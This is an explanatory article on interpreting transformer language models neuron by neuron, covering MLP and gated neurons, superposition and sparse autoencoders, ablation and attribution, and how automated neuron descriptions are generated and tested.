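# Interpreting transformers neuron by neuron: methods, limits and the comparison with learned features

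## What a neuron is and what it takes to explain one

Neuron-level interpretability is an approach to understanding artificial neural networks by describing their hidden units, called neurons, one at a time. Researchers try to establish which inputs make a neuron respond, what its response contributes to the output, and what changes when they switch it off. The approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a trained network's behaviour. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and almost all of these share a design called the transformer. Researchers disagree on whether single neurons are the right parts to divide a transformer into. Much of the disagreement depends on what a neuron is and what an explanation of one should include.

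### From tokens to the MLP layer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Inside the transformer, each token position has a vector of up to several thousand numbers. The vector starts as a learned representation of the token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of this running vector as a "residual stream". A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into logits.

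Every layer, or transformer block, has two parts. Attention carries information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions up to that point and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward layer" in older papers) then processes each position separately. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

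In its older form an MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving aside a rescaling step that comes before it, the layer takes the residual stream vector x and computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps x to a wider vector, commonly four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. The classic choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W₂ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

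A neuron is one entry of the wide vector in the middle. Its activation is the single number that stands there after the nonlinearity, and it takes a new value at every token position. If kᵢ is the row of W₁ that feeds neuron i, and vᵢ is the column of W₂ that the neuron multiplies, the same formula becomes a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b₂, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The neuron's output vector, vᵢ, is fixed once training ends, and only the amount aᵢ varies with the text. This decomposition is exact and requires no further training, which is a large part of neurons' appeal as units of explanation.

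### Neurons as keys and values

Geva and colleagues proposed reading each term of the sum as a memory entry. The vector kᵢ is a key, and the activation is large when the residual stream points in a similar direction. The output vector vᵢ is the value stored under that key, and the activation sets how much of it enters the sum.

They tested the reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer and 65,536 in all. To examine the keys, they picked ten random neurons from each layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in language processing described any pattern that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the retrieved sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. In the lower nine layers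 most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes", which activated a neuron in the first layer. In the upper layers more patterns concerned meaning, including one for text about television shows in layer 16.

Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector, or value, by the matrix the model uses to score words, which ranks the whole vocabulary. They then compared the top-ranked word with the word that followed the training example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose to 3.5 percent from layer 11 upward, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random guess.

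The evidence for keys is therefore much stronger than the evidence for values. The word comparison was a strict test, though, because a neuron may promote many related words, and the true next word is only one of them. Geva and colleagues also suggest that the lower layers may not share the coordinates of the final vocabulary, in which case the ranking would miss whatever those layers add.

Each key matched an average of 3.6 patterns, so many neurons matched more than one idea. And because a typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, the layer's combined output often differed from that of any single neuron. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top word of any neuron in it. Even so, the key-value reading remains in use, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

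### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most recent open models have replaced the two-matrix layer with a gated one, which uses three matrices. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo among the model families that use the variant called SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma uses a close relative, GeGLU. A gated neuron has two input vectors, usually called gate and up, and one output vector w. Its activation is

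a = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

and it adds a × w to the residual stream. SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smoothed version of ReLU: SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For large positive z it is close to z. For large negative z it is close to zero, and in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest.

Suppose that at some token the gate product is 2 and the up product is −1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, and 1.76 × −1.5 is about −2.64, so the neuron subtracts about 2.64 times its output vector w. If the up product were +1.5, the neuron would add about 2.64 times w instead.

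| Gate product | Up product | SiLU(gate) | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 | adds w strongly |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 | subtracts w strongly |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.40 | subtracts w weakly |
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.27 | 0.40 | adds w weakly |
| −6 | −1.5 | −0.01 | 0.02 | almost none |

A gated neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions, depending on the text, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or stay at zero. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with an imagined neuron whose gate vector matches the expectation that a verb comes next, and whose up and output vectors both lie along the direction for the word "review". When a verb is expected and "review" is already a candidate, the neuron strengthens that candidate. If the stream instead points away from "review", the up product is negative and the neuron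 pushes the stream further away. A list of the texts with the highest activations would show only one of these two effects.

For this reason, many researchers now explain a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call them its two poles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, include the sign in the name, so L23/N8079- is the negative pole of neuron 8,079 in layer 23. Which pole ends up negative in training is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both the up vector and the output vector does not change the neuron's behaviour.

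*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron promotes the name "John" in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in an unrelated question about the author of the fourth Gospel. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it contributes −w, and looking up the words that +w promotes would misidentify what the neuron promotes.

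The weak activations in the third and fourth rows of the table matter for at least some neurons, so the common practice of treating SiLU as if it were ReLU is a mistake for those neurons. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports an experiment that reversed the sign of the negative values leaving the nonlinearity in the top 2 percent of neurons, ranked by a statistical measure called Wasserstein distance. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing those values did more harm than deleting them, so the network evidently depends on their sign.

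### Why the neuron axes are special

A vector can be described in infinitely many coordinate systems. The argument for paying more attention to the axes of single neurons than to directions that mix several neurons is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have values of 1 and −1 before a ReLU, the ReLU outputs 1 and 0. If the coordinates are first rotated by 45 degrees, the pair becomes 1.41 and 0, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The result therefore depends on which axes the ReLU acts along. Researchers call a set of axes singled out by the architecture a privileged basis.

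The residual stream has no such axes by design. The model reads from it and writes to it only through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into every matrix, and get a model that computes the same function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did almost exactly this to a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing one normalisation step that depends slightly on the axes. The loss, the measure of prediction error used in training, hardly changed.

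However, values in trained models are less even across coordinates than the theory predicts. In the same study, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes reached extreme values, and such spikes should not occur if information is spread across the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They provisionally attributed the spikes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports a later experiment that supports this explanation. A small, 12-million-parameter model developed the spikes under Adam, but models trained with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method, did not.

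An MLP layer's output is expressed in the coordinates of the residual stream, so a single coordinate of that output is not a neuron in the sense used here. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and other units used those output coordinates as the neuron baseline. A privileged basis is only a reason to look at neurons first, because an axis can matter to the computation and still carry a mixture of meanings.

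### Polysemantic neurons and learned features

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. The best-known polysemantic neuron, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define polysemanticity more strictly than most usage does. They require that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation, and that changing those activations affects the behaviour tied to each concept. Any definition leaves room for judgement about what counts as one concept. For example, the two "John" settings above are unrelated as topics, but the neuron makes the same contribution in both.

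The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, the meaningful units are directions that involve many neurons. A learned feature is such a direction, found by training a second model on the network's activations.

The commonest tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation vector x, taken from the residual stream or from elsewhere in the network, the encoder computes a much longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

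f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output. It therefore substitutes for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only re-describes the result.

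Both tools approximate the network, and the error can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers inserted the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into OpenAI's GPT-4. This raised GPT-4's prediction error to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Neurons were the first units that researchers tried to interpret in deep networks, initially in image models. As researchers found more polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis gained acceptance around 2022, they turned to learned features, and by mid-2024 they were extracting them from models with billions of parameters. In 2026 some researchers returned to neurons. Arora and colleagues, at the research group Transluce and Stanford University, traced behaviours through small sets of neurons. In October, Nick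 Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons already have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. Shone, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Dunlap, also of Anthropic, published two posts the same month. Objections followed within days. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai measured 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token, even though these make up a smaller share of the total.

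The other older unit of analysis is the layer. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property such as grammatical number from the whole vector at a given depth. They may also edit or remove an entire layer. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that layers divide a network any more naturally than neurons do, because some representations appear to span several layers and experiments that alter one layer at a time suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit.

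### Ablation and attribution

Ablation is the more direct of the two standard ways to measure how much an output depends on any given unit. The researcher fixes the unit's activation at zero (zero ablation) or at its average over some collection of texts (mean ablation), runs the model again and compares the outputs. Zero ablation is simple, but the unit may seldom be zero in context, so the rest of the network may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the unit's usual role. Mean ablation reduces that risk and removes only the difference between the unit's activation on the current text and its average.

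Ablating every neuron in turn takes one run per neuron, which is expensive when there are hundreds of thousands. Attribution estimates the effect of all of them from one forward and one backward pass. Let m be some number that summarises the output, such as the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Dallas". In its simplest form, the attribution of a neuron with activation a is

attribution = a × ∂m/∂a

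The derivative is the slope, or how fast m changes with the activation. Multiplying it by a extends that slope in a straight line back to zero, so the product estimates how much m would drop under zero ablation. For the neuron worked out earlier, with activation −2.64, a slope of −0.5 would give an attribution of +1.32, so the negative activation would favour "Austin". Where the network's response curves between zero and the actual activation, attribution and ablation can disagree, and ablation is then the better guide to what the model would do.

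### Three demands on an explanation

Researchers want different things from an explanation of a neuron. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explanations of what causes a component to activate from explanations of what its activation does downstream, and they treat practical use as a further test of either. An explanation can therefore be judged by whether it predicts when the neuron fires, whether it states what the neuron does to the output, and whether it lets someone change the model's behaviour predictably.

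A description can predict when a neuron activates without explaining what it outputs. In the study by Geva and colleagues, many lower-layer neurons had patterns that the students could recognise, but the words their output vectors promoted had no visible relation to what came next. An existing automated description of when the "John" neuron activates does not mention John, although the neuron contributes that name in both settings.

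A neuron's effect on the output is also difficult to state. Ranking the vocabulary by the neuron's output vector captures only the direct effect, which travels straight through the residual stream to the logits. Later layers also take the stream as input, and a neuron in the middle of the network may matter mainly through them. Ablation measures both the direct and indirect effects, but only on the texts tested.

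A neuron adds a variable amount of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers already change model behaviour by adding vectors there, a technique called steering, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Knowing a neuron's effect may therefore help control the model's behaviour, though Barez and colleagues caution that locating a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee reliable control.

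A label such as "promotes John" needs testing at the strengths at which the neuron actually activates, and in combination with the neurons that are active alongside it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives one reason why. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks when he added it at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. He optimised the vectors to have these properties, so the result does not establish that a model's own neurons behave this way.

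A study's verdict on neurons depends partly on what it requires of an explanation. The automated explanations that helped discredit neurons in 2023 were scored on how well they predicted activations. Shone and Dunlap reach a more favourable conclusion largely because they start from what each neuron adds to the output.

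## Reading and describing what makes a neuron fire

The oldest way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs to which it responds most strongly. A researcher runs a large corpus of text through the model and records the neuron's activation at every token. They then rank the passages by their highest activation, read the first ten or twenty, and name whatever those passages have in common. Geva and colleagues used this method when they asked graduate students to describe 25 sentence beginnings for each neuron. The method requires no labelled data and no prior guess about what the neuron responds to. But the label depends on the corpus and on how far down the ranking the researcher reads, and much of the later argument about neurons concerns those two choices.

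### Sentiment, single words and positions

The best-known early example of a meaningful neuron in a language model comes from a recurrent network. Recurrent networks predate transformers and process text one step at a time, carrying a single state vector forward. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a 4,096-unit recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character). They then fitted simple classifiers to the units' final values for tasks such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and found that one unit's contribution stood out from the rest.

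On IMDB film reviews, that unit's values fell into two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on the unit classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88 percent. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at +1 or −1 during text generation, the network produced mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, although the negative ones sometimes contained a positive sentence.

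So a network can develop a single unit for an abstract property without being given labels for it. But the case is weak evidence about neurons in general, because it concerns one unit in 4,096, found in a search for sentiment. The reviewer's opinion is also unusually useful for predicting the rest of a product review.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) surveyed the neurons of OPT, a family of transformers from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either exactly zero or active at a given token, and they recorded only whether it was active.

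In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, forum posts, computer code, legal documents and other text. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons activated less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers deal with a limited number of word-level patterns, so a large model can reserve a neuron for one pattern, while the finer distinctions of meaning in later layers are too numerous for that.

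The search for token detectors covered the living neurons in the first half of the layers. A neuron counted as a token detector if it responded to between one and five tokens, activated at least 95 percent of the time when one of them appeared, and had at least 95 percent of its activations on those tokens. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers mostly covered different tokens, and together they covered more than 10,000.

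In more than 80 percent of cases, the detector's output vector pointed away from the token that triggered it. The "weather" neuron, for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". The vector at each position initially represents the current token but must end up representing the next one. These neurons apparently help remove information about the current token.

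Other neurons responded to position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular intervals along the text, regardless of content, and together they covered every position. A list of top passages would be misleading for such a neuron, because a person would look for a common theme in the passages instead of checking the positions where the neuron fired.

The census produced some of the cleanest descriptions of neurons, with explicit tests for both missed and false activations. However, the token detectors make up well under one percent of the more than two million MLP neurons in the largest OPT model. The pattern also depended on the model's design. The 350-million-parameter model, which normalises after each block instead of before it, had no dead neurons. The method does not carry over directly to gated neurons, which are rarely at exactly zero.

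### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A coherent list of top passages can suggest a meaning that disappears when the corpus changes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studies a Google transformer that produces representations of whole sentences. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and ranked them within each source.

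The Quora sentences that most strongly activated one unit, neuron 221, were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each list alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels have nothing obvious in common.

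An experiment tested how general the problem was by giving annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's vector space, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons and in only 4 of the 29 sets drawn at random, but they also found one in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions. Across the four sources, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

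Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences from each source that activate a neuron most strongly come from that source's own region. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people differ in how readily they recognise a pattern, with one annotator reporting 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

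This study found that the coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector are no more readable than random directions. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the result is weak evidence about MLP neurons. But if arbitrary directions also yield coherent top passages, coherence alone is poor evidence that any unit, including an MLP neuron, is a meaningful part of the network.

Some patterns held across corpora. The researchers paired each neuron with common words and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. Within a single source, 23 to 30 percent of pairs showed such a trend. In all four sources, 1.9 percent did, which is far more than expected by chance but far less than in any one source.

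The obvious remedy is a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes experiments on neurons that promote one particular next token, using prompts from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Every neuron's top prompts came from at least two of these datasets, so a shared pattern is harder to attribute to one source. The paper concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations occurred in only one kind of text. Mixing sources also helps only with the kinds of text included in the corpus.

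Even with a varied corpus, a list of top passages leaves out a neuron's weaker activations. A neuron that activates on 5 percent of the tokens in a ten-million-token corpus activates half a million times, so the top 20 passages are a tiny, extreme sample. A label based on them is fine if the weaker activations occur on the same kind of input, but it misses most of what the neuron does if they occur on other kinds of input and affect the output.

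### Using one model to describe another

Reading top passages by hand does not scale to whole models. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 MLP neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had the much larger GPT-4 describe all of them. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the passages that activate a neuron most, with the activation marked beside each token, and writes a short description.
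2. GPT-4 then receives the description and some passages, this time without the activations. It predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. This step is called simulation.
3. A program compares the simulated activations with the real ones.

The score is the ordinary correlation coefficient. If sₜ is the simulated activation at token t, aₜ the real one, and s̄ and ā their averages, then

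score = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σ(sₜ − s̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)²)

A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Many neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample might contain no activation to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top passages and random ones.

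They designed a second, causal score as well. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give it in a form that simplifies to

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Here D(simulated) is how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(average) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. A description scores 1 if its simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4 was writing descriptions with information that it could use in simulation but no human would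 understand.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's shorter account of the work, reports that the "vast majority" of descriptions scored badly, though over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8. Scores fell towards the later layers, and fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models. Cammarata, who started the project, later put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7 percent by the team's most generous measure.

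A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple pattern, that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that GPT-4 could not apply its own description. In one experiment, Bills and colleagues started with random directions in a layer and repeatedly adjusted each one to raise its score. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 these directions averaged 0.718 on the mixed passages, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. GPT-4 could therefore describe and simulate some directions well, so its limitations cannot be the whole reason for the neurons' low scores. But these directions were optimised for how well GPT-4 could describe and simulate them, so they need not be the ones the network uses.

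The method also leaves out everything that happens after a neuron activates. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences, and its description would be the same in either case.

### Checking descriptions for errors and causal effect

Even the best of these descriptions were unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored 0.8 or more. They took each description to mean that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

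To look for false positives, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for text that did activate the neuron and checked whether the description covered it. They then computed two rates:

precision = share of the text fitting the description that activated the neuron

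recall = share of the text activating the neuron that fitted the description

The descriptions' precision averaged 0.64 and their recall 0.50. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for colour words responded to "violet" but not to "magenta". Still, F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 for the real descriptions, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons.

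Huang and colleagues explain how a faulty description can score so well. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and a description that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong. The error only shows up in the score if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages used for scoring. If a fraction p of passages contains "2001", the chance of that is

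1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With one passage in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5 percent, so the faulty description will nearly always get a perfect score. Random text seldom contains the near misses that would show a description is too broad.

The causal test was stricter. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers reran this prompt but gave a neuron the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, swapping the values of larger and larger groups of neurons.

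Huang and colleagues first chose neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept. Swapping these neurons had about the same effect as swapping randomly chosen ones, except for a modest advantage with numbers. The effect was much larger when they chose neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that tracked it best accounted for 80 percent of the layer's effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and they found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

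They conclude that individual neurons are probably the wrong unit for understanding causal effects. The single-neuron result is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it looks, because the test requires one neuron to carry the whole concept. If 50 neurons each contribute part of the year, all 50 could have accurate descriptions and still fail. The comparison between the two ways of choosing neurons is stronger evidence against them, because the layer did contain neurons that mattered for these concepts and GPT-4's descriptions did not identify them.

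Some errors also come from the vagueness of English. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts a response to question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

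### Better describers

Later work tested how much of the problem came from the describer. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the team collected the top passages for each sign separately. For one neuron, one set of passages referred to the American west coast and the other to the east.

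The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For each pole of a sample of neurons, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote 50 candidates from different selections of top passages. Another small model, which the team had trained as a simulator, scored each candidate by correlation on held-out passages. The team then trained GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring candidates and, for the final database, kept the best of 25 candidates from the trained version. The cost was about $0.046 per neuron, or some $21,000 for the whole model.

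A neuron's score can depend heavily on how its description is worded. For one neuron in the last layer, a candidate description that mentioned technical information and official documents scored 0.01, while another that listed fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A method that produced only one description might have recorded this neuron as uninterpretable. Some of the 2023 failures probably happened this way, although the two studies used different models and mixtures of passages, so their scores are not directly comparable.

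The automated descriptions averaged 0.61, slightly above the 0.55 for descriptions written by human experts. The comparison gives the automated method an advantage, because it selects its descriptions by this kind of score and people do not write with the score in mind. Even so, the 2023 complaint that automated descriptions were worse than human ones no longer holds.

The scoring still relied heavily on top passages, using the 20 strongest and 5 random ones for each pole. Choi and colleagues note that the neurons that matter most for a particular output often activate below this top range, where the description may not apply. The description of the "John" neuron that did not mention John came from this database, so a low-cost, high-scoring describer can still miss what a neuron contributes. EleutherAI, a research group that has compared ways of scoring descriptions of learned features, warns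 that simulation scores favour recall and that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of precision. This is the same weakness Huang and colleagues found with the year 2001.

### Grouping activations by what they do

The descriptions so far are based on what the texts that activate a neuron have in common. Tigges and colleagues instead grouped a neuron's activations by the computation around them. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative groups of neurons. For a strong activation, they used attribution to trace which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used it. This gives a small circuit around the neuron for that one activation. They then clustered the circuits and called each cluster a mode.

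Two passages on unrelated subjects can thus belong to one mode if the neuron takes part in the same computation in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with a much larger causal effect than the others. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they found that even these had few modes.

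Counting a neuron's functions by its modes is better than relying on a reader's sense of whether two topics are related. The count still requires judgement, because someone has to decide how similar two circuits must be to share a cluster, and attribution is itself an approximation. The analysis also concentrates on strong activations, roughly the highest and lowest 3 percent of each neuron's range, on the grounds that these account for most of the neuron's influence. inneratom-ai points out that the evidence for this includes a sparsity experiment on this one model.

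The team next had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds because, as EleutherAI notes, random passages are easy to reject. A judge could do well with a description that was much too broad. Base rates are also a problem. Suppose the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so the neuron would fire strongly in only 16 percent of the passages flagged. A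 harder version of the test would use passages that nearly fit the description, as Huang and colleagues did.

The simulation test is more demanding because it measures effects on the model. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues replaced the lost activations with values that a judge model had predicted from the description, token by token, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predicted values recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage. If ablation raised the prediction error by 1 unit and 0.8 of that was restorable, the predicted values would recover about 0.58.

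This resembles the ablation score that Bills and colleagues proposed but seldom used, and it partly answers the objection that describing a neuron's inputs doesn't show its causal effect. A description that repairs most of the damage must track activations that matter. But the result applies to the neuron's high activations, and it concerns when and how strongly the neuron fires. The repaired neuron still adds its own fixed output vector, so the description can succeed without identifying what that vector does.

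In another test, a model used the description to write new text that would make the neuron fire. These passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture a real cause of firing. If a label reflected only an accident of the corpus, like the song titles for BERT's neuron 221, text exaggerating it should not have beaten every passage in a corpus of that size. The test is weaker evidence that a description is complete, because generated examples can miss some of a unit's modes, as EleutherAI points out. Text written from the word "Colorado" might activate the Colorado neuron to a record level but would never reveal its response to tornadoes.

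### Ninety percent with one main job

Cammarata gives the most quoted estimate of how many neurons are interpretable. In preliminary audits of another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and his team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

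He warns that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, less strongly to stories of other voyages, and more weakly still to steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. In his experience, including weak activations mostly adds related topics and seldom makes a comprehensible neuron incomprehensible.

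How a researcher sets the activation threshold matters too. Keeping the top few percent of a neuron's activations gives a very different sample from keeping those above some fraction of its maximum if the neuron has a few extreme values and many moderate ones. Cammarata doubts that one standard suits every neuron. The figure also depends on what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two.

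His tool made at least one systematic error. It judged each activation only by the preceding text, which made neurons look more arbitrary than they are. For example, some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated to the preceding text but came just before the word "boat", so they make sense as predictions. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He considers a single score unimportant but included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

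The rise from 1.7 percent in 2023 to 90 percent in 2026 therefore does not measure how much models have changed. Bills and colleagues scored whole neurons in GPT-2 against a numerical threshold. Cammarata's team judged each pole of a neuron separately, in a far newer model and with better tools, and allowed for related offshoots. Each of these differences raises the figure or plausibly could. Cammarata also expects offshoots because he believes neurons grow outwards from one function into neighbouring ones, and someone without that expectation might count more of them as separate functions. The estimate supports the view that most neurons have a recognisable theme when they fire strongly, but it does not establish that a short label predicts the rest of their behaviour.

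### Texts that an ordinary corpus leaves out

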